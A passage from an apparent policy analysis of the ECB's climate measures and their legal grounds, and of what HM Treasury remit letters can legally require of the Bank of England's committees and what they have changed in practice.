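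The climate factor took effect on 15 June 2026, and the ECB plans to extend it to some bank loans to companies at the end of 2027 at the earliest (ECB, 2026). The factor can reduce the amount a bank can borrow against its bonds by at most 5%, for example from €90 million to €85.5 million. The bank can often avoid this reduction by pledging other collateral. ESG Today's *ECB Expands Application of Climate Risk Factors in Collateral Framework* notes that the ECB expected little immediate effect, because banks use few corporate bonds as collateral. Extending the factor to loans should have a larger effect.

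### Which legal grounds did the ECB give?

| Measure | Grounds the ECB gave | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and climate action plan (2021) | Price stability; secondary objective | Strategy updated in 2025 |
| Tilting of corporate bond purchases (2022) | Financial risk to the ECB's balance sheet; secondary objective | Ended with reinvestments in 2024 |
| Climate factor for corporate bonds (2025) | Risk that collateral loses value, which could weaken a key tool for price stability | In force |
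| Climate factor for company loans (2026) | Risk that collateral loses value | Planned |

None of these measures rested on the secondary objective alone. The ECB did not mention it when announcing the climate factor, even though the bank had already used the objective once, for the tilt, and no court had objected.

Financial risk is a legally safer justification for the ECB's measures than the secondary objective. The ECB's 2024 report treats protecting itself against financial losses as part of carrying out monetary policy. When the ECB acts for this reason, it doesn't need to show that it is supporting another institution's policy, and lawyers cannot easily accuse it of making economic policy. The climate factor fits this justification well, since the ECB sets it using a stress test and applies it where a loss would fall.

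The tilt is less convincing as risk management. The ECB said it wanted the tilt to encourage companies to cut emissions, and it has judged the results mostly by tonnes of carbon rather than by losses avoided. The justification for the tilt therefore seems to have rested at least partly on the secondary objective.

The 2025 strategy assessment did not change this pattern. The ECB (2025) largely confirmed its 2021 approach and expects its next assessment in 2030. The new statement mentions artificial intelligence only as one of the structural shifts that make inflation harder to predict.

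### Mission creep, or too little?

Some critics think the ECB should never have taken up climate policy. Jens Weidmann, who led Germany's central bank until the end of 2021, accepted that central banks must manage climate-related financial risks, but opposed using bond purchases to favour green companies. He thought elected governments should make such choices. The American economist John Cochrane went further in a 2020 piece with "mission creep" in its title. He denied that climate change poses a financial risk over any period for which one can sensibly assess banks' risks, and warned that central banks that take up political causes will lose their independence.

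Cochrane's first point is partly a question of fact, and the ECB has some evidence against it. Its 2022 stress test of its own balance sheet included a sudden jump in the carbon price and a severe flood, as well as three long-term scenarios. In every scenario, corporate bonds contributed more to the increase in risk than any other asset. But these are scenarios rather than observed losses, and a maximum reduction of 5% does not suggest that the ECB expects a collapse in value. Weidmann's objection is harder to answer with data. It applies more strongly to the tilt than to the climate factor, because the tilt was meant to change what companies do.

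Others think that the ECB has done far too little. Positive Money argues that dependence on fossil fuels caused much of the inflation of 2022, and that the ECB's response made it more expensive to invest in reducing that dependence. It wants different interest rates for different sectors. When the ECB announced the climate factor, Green Central Banking's *ECB adds climate to its collateral framework* (2025) quoted a researcher at Positive Money Europe who called it a good start but wanted cheaper borrowing for sustainable businesses. Within the ECB, Schnabel had also said that its measures fell short of the Paris Agreement, and had suggested green lending operations for when monetary policy needed to become expansionary again.

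These proposals would give the secondary objective a much larger role. The ECB can easily present a 5% haircut on risky collateral as prudence, but a lower interest rate for wind farms looks more like industrial policy. The ECB would have to explain why it, rather than a government, should provide the subsidy.

### Why climate was a favourable case

Elderson (2025), in *Deepening our commitment to confronting the climate and nature crises*, calls central banks "policy takers" on climate, and the EU had already set a precise policy for the ECB to follow. The EU adopted the European Climate Law in June 2021, days before the ECB published its new strategy. The law binds the EU to cut net emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and to reach climate neutrality by 2050. The ECB refers to this law in its *Climate-related financial disclosures* when it describes the path for its portfolios.

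The Treaties also mention the environment in several places, including Article 3 TEU and Article 11 TFEU. Elderson adds Article 7 TFEU, which he reads as requiring the ECB to act consistently with EU law, including environmental law. Few other policies are supported by so many Treaty provisions.

Finally, climate change poses financial risks that the ECB can estimate, though imperfectly. The ECB could score companies because they report their emissions in tonnes, and the same data help show who would lose most from a higher carbon price.

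The ECB's experience with nature loss suggests how much this last condition matters. In 2025 it added the words "and nature degradation" to its strategy, and the treaty articles on the environment cover nature as well as climate. But Elderson points out that no single metric captures what ecosystems provide, and admits that the ECB does not yet have the tools to fully assess what their decline means for its mandate. The ECB has published an indicator showing that about 30% of its corporate bonds are in utilities, food and real estate, the three sectors most exposed to nature loss, but it has not yet changed a haircut or a bond purchase in response.

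## What can a Treasury remit letter make the Bank of England do?

The ECB has to work out for itself which economic policies to support. The Bank of England has less to work out, because British law lets the Treasury define the government's economic policy in a letter. People often talk about "the remit letter" as if there were only one, but the Treasury writes to four of the Bank's committees:

- the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets interest rates
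- the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches over the financial system as a whole
- the Prudential Regulation Committee (PRC), which supervises individual banks and insurers
- a newer committee that regulates part of the market infrastructure

It writes to them under different sections of the law, and what a committee has to do with its letter depends on the section.

HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Prudential Regulation Committee* (2024) and *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) describe the government's economic policy in almost the same words, starting with the aim of "broad-based and resilient growth". In the FPC's letter, this description specifies what the committee must support under an objective it has a legal duty to pursue, whereas in the PRC's letter it only introduces a list of matters for the committee to consider.

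Nearly all the rules about these letters are in the Bank of England Act 1998, which Parliament has since amended heavily. Before 1998 the Bank had no statutory objectives. Governors were still arguing in the 1990s that this left the Bank freer to act in the public interest, according to *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground.

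### The MPC: the Treasury defines the objective

Section 11 of the 1998 Act gives the Bank two objectives for monetary policy. The primary one is price stability. The secondary one, "subject to that", is to support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. The words "subject to that" put price stability first, much as "without prejudice" does in Article 127.

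Section 12 lets the Treasury specify, by written notice, what price stability consists of and what the government's economic policy "is to be taken to be". The Treasury must specify both at least once a year, publish the notice and lay it before Parliament. It uses the first power to set the 2% inflation target. The ECB chose its own target, so the British government has more control than euro-area governments over even its central bank's primary objective.

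The phrase "to be taken to be" prevents arguments about what the policy really is. Suppose a minister promises in a speech to revive coastal towns. If the Treasury leaves the promise out of its notice, the MPC does not have to support it. If the notice includes it, the MPC cannot object that the government has so far shown little interest in coastal towns. Politicians could not bind the ECB in this way, but in Britain, Parliament gave the Treasury the job of specifying the policy.

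The Treasury can define only economic policy, so a notice about the school curriculum would probably have no effect. Section 11 also names growth and employment, so the Treasury can decide the government's objectives for them but cannot use a notice to tell the MPC to disregard either.

A notice also specifies only the goal. This part of the Act gives the Treasury no power to make recommendations to the MPC, and the committee's nine members vote on how to pursue their objectives. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the minister who heads the Treasury, appoints four of the nine, which gives the government a slower way to influence the committee. The MPC's main tool is a single interest rate for the whole economy, so the secondary objective matters mostly when the committee decides how quickly to bring inflation back to target.

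### The FPC: a definition and recommendations in one letter

Parliament created the FPC after the 2008 financial crisis, and its powers came into force in April 2013. Under section 9C, it must exercise its functions with a view to contributing to the Bank's financial stability objective, which is to protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system. Subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. The committee contributes to financial stability mainly by identifying, monitoring and reducing systemic risks, which are risks to all or a significant part of the UK financial system, including those that arise abroad.

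Section 9D gives the Treasury the same power as section 12 to specify the government's economic policy, and the Treasury must use it every calendar year. But the Treasury cannot define financial stability. Under section 9E, it can only recommend matters that the FPC should regard as relevant to the FPC's understanding of the financial stability objective. It can also make recommendations about the FPC's responsibility for each of its objectives and about other matters to which the FPC should have regard.

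HM Treasury puts the specification and the recommendations in one document. In the October 2026 letter, part A specifies the economic policy and the recommendations begin in part B. Readers therefore have to check which part a sentence is in to know how much force it has.

The FPC must respond to every recommendation in writing. It can report what it has done, state that it intends to act, or give its reasons for not acting. The Treasury publishes the reply and lays it before Parliament. This arrangement is usually called "comply or explain". For example, the Bank of England's *Response from the Financial Policy Committee* answers the recommendations of November 2024.

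### How a specification differs from a recommendation

Suppose the government wants fewer people to buy second homes, as in the earlier example, and the Chancellor adds this aim, in identical words, to the description of economic policy in the letters to the MPC, FPC and PRC.

The MPC would then have a statutory duty to support the policy, as long as this did not harm price stability. But it could do very little, because a higher interest rate would also hit first-time buyers. The FPC would have a similar duty, subject to financial stability. It has better tools. For instance, it can make banks hold more capital against residential mortgages, so it would have to seriously consider that. The PRC would not gain a duty to support the policy, but if the Chancellor also made the aim a formal recommendation, it would have to consider it and reply.

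Now suppose the Chancellor leaves the description of economic policy alone and instead recommends that the FPC raise capital requirements on second-home mortgages. Although this names a specific measure, it is legally weaker than changing that description, because the FPC's objectives stay the same and it can decline if it gives reasons. When the Treasury specifies a policy, it changes what the committee must aim at, but the committee still chooses the measures.

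Even a specified policy does not oblige the FPC to take any particular step. Section 9F requires the FPC to have regard to whether a burden is proportionate to its expected benefits. The FPC must also try, so far as its own objectives allow, to avoid prejudicing the objectives of the other financial regulators. If it examined the second-home policy and concluded that every available measure would do more harm than good, it would probably have done its duty.

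It is less clear whether the FPC could act if second-home mortgages posed no risk to financial stability. There is a similar dispute over whether the ECB's secondary objective can justify a measure on its own. Under section 9C, the FPC must exercise its functions with a view to both objectives, so on a generous reading a measure need only support government policy without harming stability. But the FPC may order only "macro-prudential" measures, a word that ordinarily refers to protecting the financial system as a whole. The Act defines the word more broadly, to cover any measure that the Treasury prescribes by order. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the ordinary meaning.

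### The growth limit in section 9C

Section 9C(4) of the 1998 Act places a limit on the FPC that has no counterpart in the MPC's objectives. Under this section, the FPC's duties on financial stability "do not require or authorise" it to exercise its functions in a way that it thinks likely to have a significant adverse effect on the financial sector's capacity to contribute to the growth of the UK economy in the medium or long term. The FPC would therefore be acting beyond its powers if it adopted such a measure.

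The limit protects only the financial sector's *capacity to contribute* to growth, and does not mention the growth of any other industry. If the FPC made loans to shopping centres more expensive, developers would build fewer shopping centres, but banks could lend the money to other businesses, so the financial sector might contribute as much to growth as before. But raising capital requirements so far that banks cut all business lending by a quarter for a decade would almost certainly breach the limit.

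Short-term harm to the economy does not make a measure unlawful either. Most measures to protect financial stability slow lending for a while, and the FPC could hardly function if that were illegal. The FPC can also argue that preventing a banking crisis does more for growth over ten years than a year of slightly faster lending would.

The test depends on what the committee thinks. A critic's gloomier forecast would not show that the FPC had exceeded its powers, unless the committee's view was one that no reasonable committee could hold. The test also restricts the Treasury, because if the FPC sincerely believes that a measure would do significant lasting damage of this kind, it has no authority to take the measure for the sake of financial stability, even if the Chancellor recommends it.

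The limit also refers only to the provisions on financial stability, subsections (1)(a) and (2), and not to subsection (1)(b), which contains the secondary objective. Read literally, it would therefore not apply to a measure that the FPC took purely to support the government's economic policy. HM Treasury's October 2026 letter describes the limit as if it covered everything the committee does. A letter cannot change the Act, but the Treasury's reading has some logic, because it would be odd if the FPC could do more damage to growth in pursuit of its secondary objective than in pursuit of its primary one. Parliament may have thought the limit unnecessary for the secondary objective because that objective already includes growth.

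In practice, the FPC has to address the growth limit whichever objective it relies on. Whenever it gives a direction or makes a recommendation to a regulator, section 9S requires it to explain why the measure is compatible with its objectives, "as read with" that limit.

### What the FPC can order, and what it can only recommend

A direction is a binding instruction to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee*. The PRA is the part of the Bank that the PRC runs, and the FCA is a separate body that mostly oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets. The regulator must comply as soon as reasonably practicable.

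An FPC direction may apply to all regulated firms or to a class of them, but not to one named firm. It cannot require the regulator to exceed its powers, and it cannot impose a deadline or a particular method. The FPC must estimate the costs and benefits where reasonably practicable, and must review each direction every year to decide whether to revoke it.

Above all, the FPC can order only the measures that the Treasury has prescribed. The Bank of England paper *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* lists three kinds: capital requirements for particular sectors, limits on residential mortgage lending, and leverage ratio requirements, which set a bank's minimum capital relative to its total assets, however safe those assets are.

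The sectoral capital tool is the closest of these to a measure aimed at one industry, but it covers only three sectors. The Bank of England Act 1998 (Macro-prudential Measures) Order 2013, as amended up to May 2024, allows the FPC to act on banks' exposures to:

- residential property
- commercial property
- other parts of the financial sector

The FPC can tell the PRA to make banks hold more capital against these exposures, or to make banks treat them as riskier, which raises the risk weight in the earlier formula.

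The list contains no technology sector, but its definition of commercial property covers any exposure that is "to any extent" secured on land or buildings used mainly for commercial or other non-residential purposes. A bank loan secured wholly or partly on a working data centre therefore seems to qualify. Exposures include items not yet on a bank's balance sheet, so a promise to lend could count too. A loan secured on a half-built data centre is a harder case, because the definition refers to property "being used", and a building site is arguably not yet in use.

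The Order also prescribes "any measure falling within a listed measure". This suggests that the FPC could single out loans on one type of commercial property, such as offices, though it might not be able to justify doing so.

Much lending to technology companies would still fall outside the tool. A bank has no commercial property exposure if it lends to a large company on the strength of the company's profits alone, or with only computer chips as security. The financial sector category might catch some bank loans to the private lenders that finance data centres, depending on how each lender is set up.

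The tool also applies only to banks incorporated in the UK, investment firms that the PRA supervises, and the holding companies of both. It does not cover the London branches of foreign banks, or the insurers and private lenders that hold some of the riskier data-centre debt.

To add another sector, the Treasury would have to make an order under section 9L after consulting the FPC. Both Houses of Parliament must normally approve a draft first. In urgent cases the Treasury can make the order at once, but it lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 days, not counting Parliament's longer breaks. The order is secondary legislation, which is much quicker to pass than an Act, but it is still new law, and a Treasury letter cannot take its place.

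Parliament has extended the FPC's powers like this before. In autumn 2014 the committee asked for powers over residential mortgages. The Bank of England Act 1998 (Macro-prudential Measures) Order 2015, which both Houses approved in draft, gave it powers over mortgages for owner-occupiers. It got equivalent powers over landlords' buy-to-let mortgages only at the end of 2016. The process can therefore take from a few months to more than two years, even when the committee and the Treasury largely agree.

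The FPC can *recommend* much more than it can order. Under section 9Q, it may make recommendations to the PRA and the FCA about how they exercise their functions, and these need not come from the list of prescribed measures. It can make them on a comply-or-explain basis, so the regulator must either act or explain why not. The FPC may also make recommendations within the Bank, including about the Bank's lending to financial institutions in general. Under section 9R, it may make recommendations to anyone else. It can also ask the Treasury for new powers of direction.

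So without a new order, the FPC could recommend that the PRA raise capital requirements on loans to an industry outside the three sectors. The PRA would then have to decide whether doing so served its own objectives, which are narrower than the FPC's.

### The PRC: matters to consider

Under section 30B, the Treasury may make recommendations to the PRC about aspects of the government's economic policy to which the committee "should have regard" when considering how to advance the PRA's objectives. The Treasury must do so at least once in each Parliament, which normally means at least once every five years. Since August 2023, the PRC has had to reply within 12 months, stating what it has done or intends to do, or why it will not act. It must then update the Treasury every year, unless the Treasury tells it that no further updates are needed.

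The PRA's objectives are in a different statute, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. There are two primary objectives and two secondary ones:

- **Safety and soundness.** The PRA must promote the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises, mainly by seeking to prevent them from harming the stability of the UK financial system.
- **Policyholder protection.** For insurers, it must also help to secure an appropriate degree of protection for policyholders.
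- **Competition (secondary).** It must facilitate effective competition in the markets for the services that these firms provide.
- **Competitiveness and growth (secondary).** It must facilitate the international competitiveness of the UK economy, particularly of financial services, and the economy's growth in the medium to long term. Parliament added this objective in 2023 and made it subject to alignment with relevant international standards.

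None of the PRA's four objectives requires it to support the government's economic policy, so the PRC only has to consider the recommendations in the Chancellor's letter and reply, however firmly the letter is worded. The Treasury can define the government's economic policy for the MPC and the FPC because their statutory objectives include supporting it.

The PRA must pursue its secondary objectives, so far as reasonably possible, when it is acting in a way that advances its primary objectives. It therefore cannot take a measure purely for the sake of growth or competition, and must also be promoting safety and soundness or protecting policyholders. Whether the ECB can act on its secondary objective alone remains an open question.

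The PRA could therefore raise capital requirements on second-home mortgages if it had good evidence that these mortgages made banks less safe, but not just because the Chancellor had written to ask for fewer second homes. It would also have to consider whether the measure would make British banks less competitive, and the Chancellor cannot excuse it from this duty by letter. Only Parliament can add, remove or reword the objectives.

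The PRA must have regard to a further list of regulatory principles in the 2000 Act. The government wants these principles to guide the regulators' long-term strategy but carry less weight in day-to-day decisions, according to Deloitte's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). The change would require the Financial Services and Markets Bill to pass. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* page (2026) shows that the Bill was still in the House of Commons on 27 November.

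### The letter on market infrastructure

The Financial Market Infrastructure Committee regulates central counterparties, which stand between the buyer and seller in a trade in case one of them fails to pay, and securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds. The Bank's secondary objective is to facilitate innovation in the services these firms provide. Section 30I lets the Treasury make recommendations on much the same terms as for the PRC, including the duty to reply within a year. The Treasury first did so in July 2025, in *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Market Infrastructure Committee*.

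The committee does not control lending to companies, so its letter has little bearing on the pace of any other industry. But it does show that a letter cannot create a new objective. HM Treasury called innovation in payments a key focus for the government, while acknowledging that the recommendations did not cover the Bank's regulation of payment systems. A year later, the government announced that it would give the Bank a secondary objective for innovation in payments and digital money, which it had to propose separately, according to Business Quarter's *UK widens Bank mandate for payments innovation* (2026).

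### Can the Treasury give the Bank an order?

The Treasury does have powers to instruct the Bank directly, but they are either subject to large exceptions or meant for emergencies.

The older power is in section 4 of the Bank of England Act 1946, which brought the Bank into public ownership. After consulting the Governor, the Treasury may give the Bank any directions that it thinks "necessary in the public interest". Parliament has since excluded three areas:

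- monetary policy, since 1998
- the Bank's functions as the PRA, since 2017
- its regulation of central counterparties and securities depositories, since 2024

These exceptions remove most of the tools that could affect lending to a particular industry. The Treasury cannot order the Bank to sell a company's bonds as part of monetary policy, or order the PRA to change a risk weight. It would also struggle to order changes to the Bank's collateral rules, because they are hard to separate from monetary policy.

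The FPC is not on the list of exceptions, so the Treasury might conceivably try to use section 4 to direct it. The attempt would face two objections. First, the 1998 Act gives the FPC its own objectives, and courts are reluctant to let a minister use a general power to override specific duties in a later statute. Second, if the Treasury ordered the FPC to give a direction to the PRA, it would be getting around Parliament's ban on the Treasury directing the PRA itself.

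No court has ruled on this, because the Treasury has never used the power. Hewitt (2026), who works at the Bank, suggests in *A balancing act in public ownership* that the power's existence as a last resort may even have helped protect the Bank's independence. Hewitt does not explain why, but a government with a formal power in reserve perhaps has less reason to seek informal control.

Section 4 also gives the Bank a power over commercial banks. If the Bank thinks it necessary in the public interest, it may make recommendations to "bankers", and with the Treasury's authorisation it may issue directions to put them into effect. The Bank has to take the first step, and the Treasury must give the banks concerned a chance to object. A recommendation may not concern the affairs of a particular customer. The text does not rule out a recommendation about lending to a whole industry, but the fewer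 companies the industry has, the closer such a recommendation comes to targeting particular customers.

The history of the 1946 Act gives a reason to read this power narrowly. Hewitt recounts that the original plan included a clause that would have let the Bank regulate what proportion of their assets banks could hold in each type. Lord Catto, then Governor, considered this "very dangerous" and persuaded the Treasury to drop it. He objected that it would bring all banks under public control, when the government had promised only to nationalise the Bank of England. If the Bank now used section 4 to limit how much banks could lend to one industry, it would be claiming something close to the power the government gave up in 1945. The Bank and the Treasury have never used this part of section 4 either.

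Section 19 of the 1998 Act gives the Treasury a separate emergency power over monetary policy. After consulting the Governor, the Treasury may give the Bank directions by order if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The order lapses after roughly 28 sitting days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. While it is in force, the Bank's usual monetary policy objectives, including price stability, do not apply. Section 19 is the only one of these provisions that removes the primary objective. But the government would have to show that extreme economic circumstances required the direction, and a wish to change the course of one industry would not normally meet that test.

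| Body | Section | Legal force | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 1998 Act, sections 11–12 | Treasury defines the inflation target and the economic policy that the MPC must support | Price stability comes first; the MPC chooses the measures |
| FPC: specified policy | 1998 Act, sections 9C–9D | Treasury defines the economic policy that the FPC must support | Financial stability comes first; the FPC can order only prescribed measures |
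| FPC: recommendations | 1998 Act, section 9E | FPC must act or explain | Cannot authorise a stability measure that the FPC thinks would breach the growth limit |
| PRC | 1998 Act, section 30B | PRC must have regard to recommendations and reply within 12 months | Cannot change the PRA's objectives in the 2000 Act |
| Financial Market Infrastructure Committee | 1998 Act, section 30I | Committee must reply within 12 months on matters to which the Bank should have regard | Covers only central counterparties and securities depositories |
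| Bank of England | 1946 Act, section 4(1) | Binding direction from the Treasury | Excludes monetary policy, the PRA's functions and the regulation of central counterparties and securities depositories |
| Commercial banks | 1946 Act, section 4(3) | Binding direction from the Bank, with Treasury authorisation | The Bank must think it necessary; may not concern a particular customer |
| Bank of England: monetary policy | 1998 Act, section 19 | Binding direction by Treasury order | Extreme economic circumstances only; needs approval by both Houses and lasts at most three months |

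## What has changed at the Bank of England when the letters changed?

A remit letter's legal force limits how much it can change, but what the letters have changed in practice is harder to establish because the Treasury and the Bank talk all year. The Governor, Andrew Bailey (2025), noted in a reply to the Treasury that he meets the Chancellor after each *Financial Stability Report*, so a letter can easily ask for something the Bank has already agreed to do. The best evidence is usually timing, especially whether a committee had started the work before the Chancellor asked for it.

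### Net zero and the Bank's corporate bonds

In March 2021 the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, changed the description of the government's economic policy in the MPC's remit. Growth now had to be environmentally sustainable and consistent with the transition to net zero, the point at which the country removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Because this was now in the remit, the MPC had to support it, subject to price stability.

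The MPC's interest rate was too blunt for this, but the Bank also owned corporate bonds, which it had first bought in 2016 to lower companies' borrowing costs. Corporate bonds made up £20 billion, or about 2%, of the £895 billion of bonds the MPC had decided to buy, and the rest were UK government bonds.

The Bank published options for greening the scheme two months after the new remit, and announced the final design in November 2021. The Bank aimed to cut the portfolio's carbon intensity, a measure of companies' emissions relative to their revenue, by 25% by 2025, and align the portfolio with net zero by 2050. It stopped buying bonds from companies that mined coal for power stations. It scored the others on how much they emitted for their size, whether their emissions were falling, whether they reported properly on climate and whether they had a target for further cuts. It then bought more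 bonds from companies that scored well for their sector and fewer from those that scored badly. An electricity company could therefore gain by being cleaner than its rivals, even though its sector pollutes far more than telecoms.

The new rules affected only the money that the Bank reinvested when old bonds matured, as with the ECB's tilt a year later. In February 2022, only three months after the Bank announced the design, the MPC voted to stop reinvesting and to sell the whole portfolio, with inflation above 5%. Sales began that September and ended in June 2023, so the Bank had no portfolio left by the date of its first target.

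This is still the clearest case of a letter changing what the Bank did. The Bank had already published an assessment of the climate risks in its own holdings in June 2020, but it did not change what it bought until the remit changed. The letter probably authorised something the Bank was already inclined to do, rather than forcing a reluctant committee to act.

### How later letters treated climate

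Sunak's successors gave climate more or less weight according to their politics. Under the Conservatives, the Treasury at some point dropped sustainable finance from the priorities it wanted the FPC to support, but it did not drop climate altogether. In May 2024 a minister defended keeping climate in the remit letters, according to Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024).

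Labour won the election that July. In November the new Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told the FPC in HM Treasury's *Recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2024) that she was "pleased to reinstate" sustainable finance as a priority. She also listed climate and nature first among the specific risks she considered relevant to financial stability. A year later, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025) kept almost the same text on climate and nature but moved it to fourth and last place. John Healey, who had replaced Reeves as Chancellor by the October 2026 letter, did not mention climate in his covering note to the FPC. But HM Treasury kept the transition to net zero in part A of that letter, so the FPC still has a duty to support it.

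The Bank responded modestly to the 2024 letters. In one paragraph of a long annex to *Response from the Prudential Regulation Committee* (Bailey, 2024), the PRC said it would keep working with an industry forum on climate risk and would update what it expects of firms. The PRA published the new expectations in December 2025. They concern how banks and insurers manage their own climate risks, and do not make borrowing cheaper for green companies. By then the Bank had sold its corporate bonds, so it could no longer tilt those holdings towards greener companies, even with the words back in the letter.

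### Growth: what the Treasury asked for and what it got

Since November 2024, chancellors have used the letters mainly to press for economic growth. Reeves asked the FPC to spend part of 2025 identifying ways the financial system could contribute more to growth without becoming less stable.

In his December 2025 reply, Bailey said that the FPC had done the work in response to this request. The committee had found obstacles to long-term investment by pension funds and insurers, to the funding of fast-growing companies and to the adoption of new technology. But most of the remedies were for other bodies to carry out, and some were already under way. For example, the FPC backed a PRA scheme that lets insurers claim favourable regulatory treatment for some new investments before getting formal approval. The PRA was already considering that scheme in December 2024, after discussions with insurers,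 and planned to consult on it in the first half of 2025.

**Bank capital.** Reeves's letter to the FPC of 26 November 2025 welcomed a review of bank capital, which her 2024 letter had not asked for. The FPC published the review's conclusions six days later. It lowered its benchmark for Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, from about 14% to about 13% of risk-weighted assets (a bank's loans and other assets, adjusted for their riskiness). For a bank with £100 billion of such assets, that is a difference of £1 billion.

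The FPC published its decision within a week of the 2025 letter, so the letter clearly did not cause it. The committee had first assessed the benchmark in 2015 and described the review as a periodic update. It attributed the reduction to changes in the system, including better measurement of risk and the reduced systemic importance of some banks. It also warned that lowering the benchmark much further could significantly reduce long-run GDP. Still, the committee had known for a year that growth was the government's first priority. That may have affected when it did the review and how it weighed the evidence, but the published documents cannot show by how much.

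The letters more plausibly influenced mortgage lending. Since 2014 the FPC has sought to limit mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of new lending. Reeves named home ownership as a priority in November 2024. In mid-2025 the FPC recommended that the PRA and the FCA let individual lenders exceed 15%, while aiming to keep the market as a whole within the limit. By December, nine lenders accounting for about 40% of mortgage lending had obtained an exemption from the individual limit.

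However, the FPC had started to relax its mortgage rules before Reeves became Chancellor. In 2022 it withdrew a separate test of whether borrowers could afford their loans, because it thought the income limit and the FCA's rules were enough. The Treasury also seems to have followed the committee at one point. In 2024 Reeves wanted to help first-time buyers who "struggle to save for a large deposit". In 2025, after the FPC had loosened the income limit, she added those who struggle to "borrow enough to own their own home".

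**The 2026 requests.** Healey's letter of 28 October 2026 again mixes thanks with pressure. He welcomed the FPC's proposals to reform the leverage framework and make it easier for banks to draw on their capital buffers, the extra capital they build up for bad times. He wanted the committee to deliver these reforms "as quickly as possible". The FPC had proposed them before he wrote, so if it carries them out, his letter will at most have sped them up.

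Two of his other requests will be better tests. He expects the next stage of the capital review to produce proposals on overlapping requirements for banks' domestic exposures, which are mainly their UK lending. He also wants the FPC to "target improving access to home ownership" without harming financial stability, and to consider how the income limit could help. This request goes further than thanking the committee for what it has done. The FPC answered the 2025 letter on 19 December, so its answer to Healey is probably only weeks away.

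The PRC's reply of December 2024 shows how a committee can answer every recommendation without changing course. The PRC replied within five weeks and arranged its work under the Chancellor's six headings, but much of that work was older than her letter, such as a January review of the rules that separate high-street banking from riskier business. The PRA's September statement on Basel 3.1, the latest international standards for bank capital, appears under three of the six headings. Bailey said that the PRA's programme fitted the first three recommendations best, because they concerned growth and competitiveness, which the PRA already had to consider.

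Bailey credited several of those changes to the PRA's secondary objective for competitiveness and growth, which came from an Act of Parliament, not a letter. He had reason to present the PRA as already working on the Chancellor's priorities, but the dates mostly support his account.

### What ministers asked for on AI in 2026

Healey wrote to the MPC and the FPC on the same day in October. According to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%* (2026), the MPC letter confirmed the inflation target and kept the facility through which the Bank holds its bonds. Inflation was more than one percentage point above target in August, so Bailey had already had to write an open letter explaining why.

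In his covering note to the FPC, Healey wrote that AI "will transform our economy and financial system" and that understanding its risks was "critical to fostering its safe adoption". He thanked the FPC for its AI work on whether firms can keep operating when technology fails and whether markets stay stable. He therefore presented the study of risk as a way to help firms adopt AI, not as a reason for them to wait.

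In both 2024 and 2025, Reeves had similarly recommended that the FPC consider the risks to financial stability from widespread adoption of AI, while recognising its economic opportunities. In a separate recommendation, she asked the FPC to support a financial sector that embraced innovation, including the safe adoption of AI.

Where these passages appear matters legally. Reeves's were recommendations, while Healey's is in a covering note. Part A of the October 2026 letter does not mention AI. It does mention growth, investment and a targeted industrial strategy, which a committee would more naturally read as reasons to support AI than to slow it.

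Ministers had made a more direct request on 28 January, when Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Peter Kyle, the business secretary, published a template letter to regulators in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026). Reeves also signed the Bank's version. They asked the Bank to publish a plan for enabling safe AI innovation, with a timeline agreed in the first half of 2026, and to report every year on how its regulation had enabled innovation and growth driven by AI.

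This was not a remit letter under the 1998 Act, but the Bank still answered it on 1 April. In *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*, deputy governors Breeden and Woods (2026) agreed to report annually, through the PRA's existing business plan and annual report. Most of their plan listed work the Bank had begun on its own, going back to a 2022 discussion paper on how its rules applied to AI. For 2026 they promised another survey of firms, a report from a consortium of public and private experts, and more guidance on managing the risks of AI models.

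Breeden and Woods also kept the Bank's technology-agnostic approach, under which the same rules apply whether or not a firm uses AI. At three roundtables in late 2025, most of the banks and insurers present saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI. The deputy governors said they would keep reviewing whether further guardrails might be needed. They mentioned frontier AI only when they said that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was helping the Bank understand how frontier AI agents might threaten financial stability.

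On the same day the Bank had to defend itself against the opposite complaint, that it was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected this accusation from the House of Commons Treasury Committee. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank was running scenarios and simulations to test the risks and was studying with foreign counterparts how AI agents might affect trading. The MPs can question the Bank in public, but ministers write its remit letters, and they were asking it to enable more innovation. In July the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) called rapidly scaling AI across the whole sector a "strategic imperative" for growth.

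Nearly all of this correspondence concerns how banks, insurers and markets use AI, not how fast developers build it. The FPC has addressed developers' finances more directly in its own work. In July 2026 the Bank of England (2026) published the committee's warning about how complex and opaque AI companies' debt is.

### Do the letters threaten independence?

The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee (2023) held an inquiry into this question and published its report in November 2023. The University of Essex's *Reassessing the independence of the Bank of England* (2023) identifies secondary objectives as one of the most prominent issues, especially whether adding climate change to the Bank's remit creates tension with monetary and financial stability.

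When peers debated the report in May 2024, one speaker for the committee said a "democratic deficit" had emerged, which could undermine confidence in the Bank and its independence. Parallel Parliament records that the committee wanted to narrow the Bank's remit and have Parliament review it every five years, which would increase Parliament's oversight of the Bank.

Parallel Parliament also records another peer's view that people exaggerate the Bank's independence, which is "always bounded by political decisions". One of the peer's examples was the Treasury's power to define price stability, which Bailey (2024) had accepted in a letter to the Lords committee that January.

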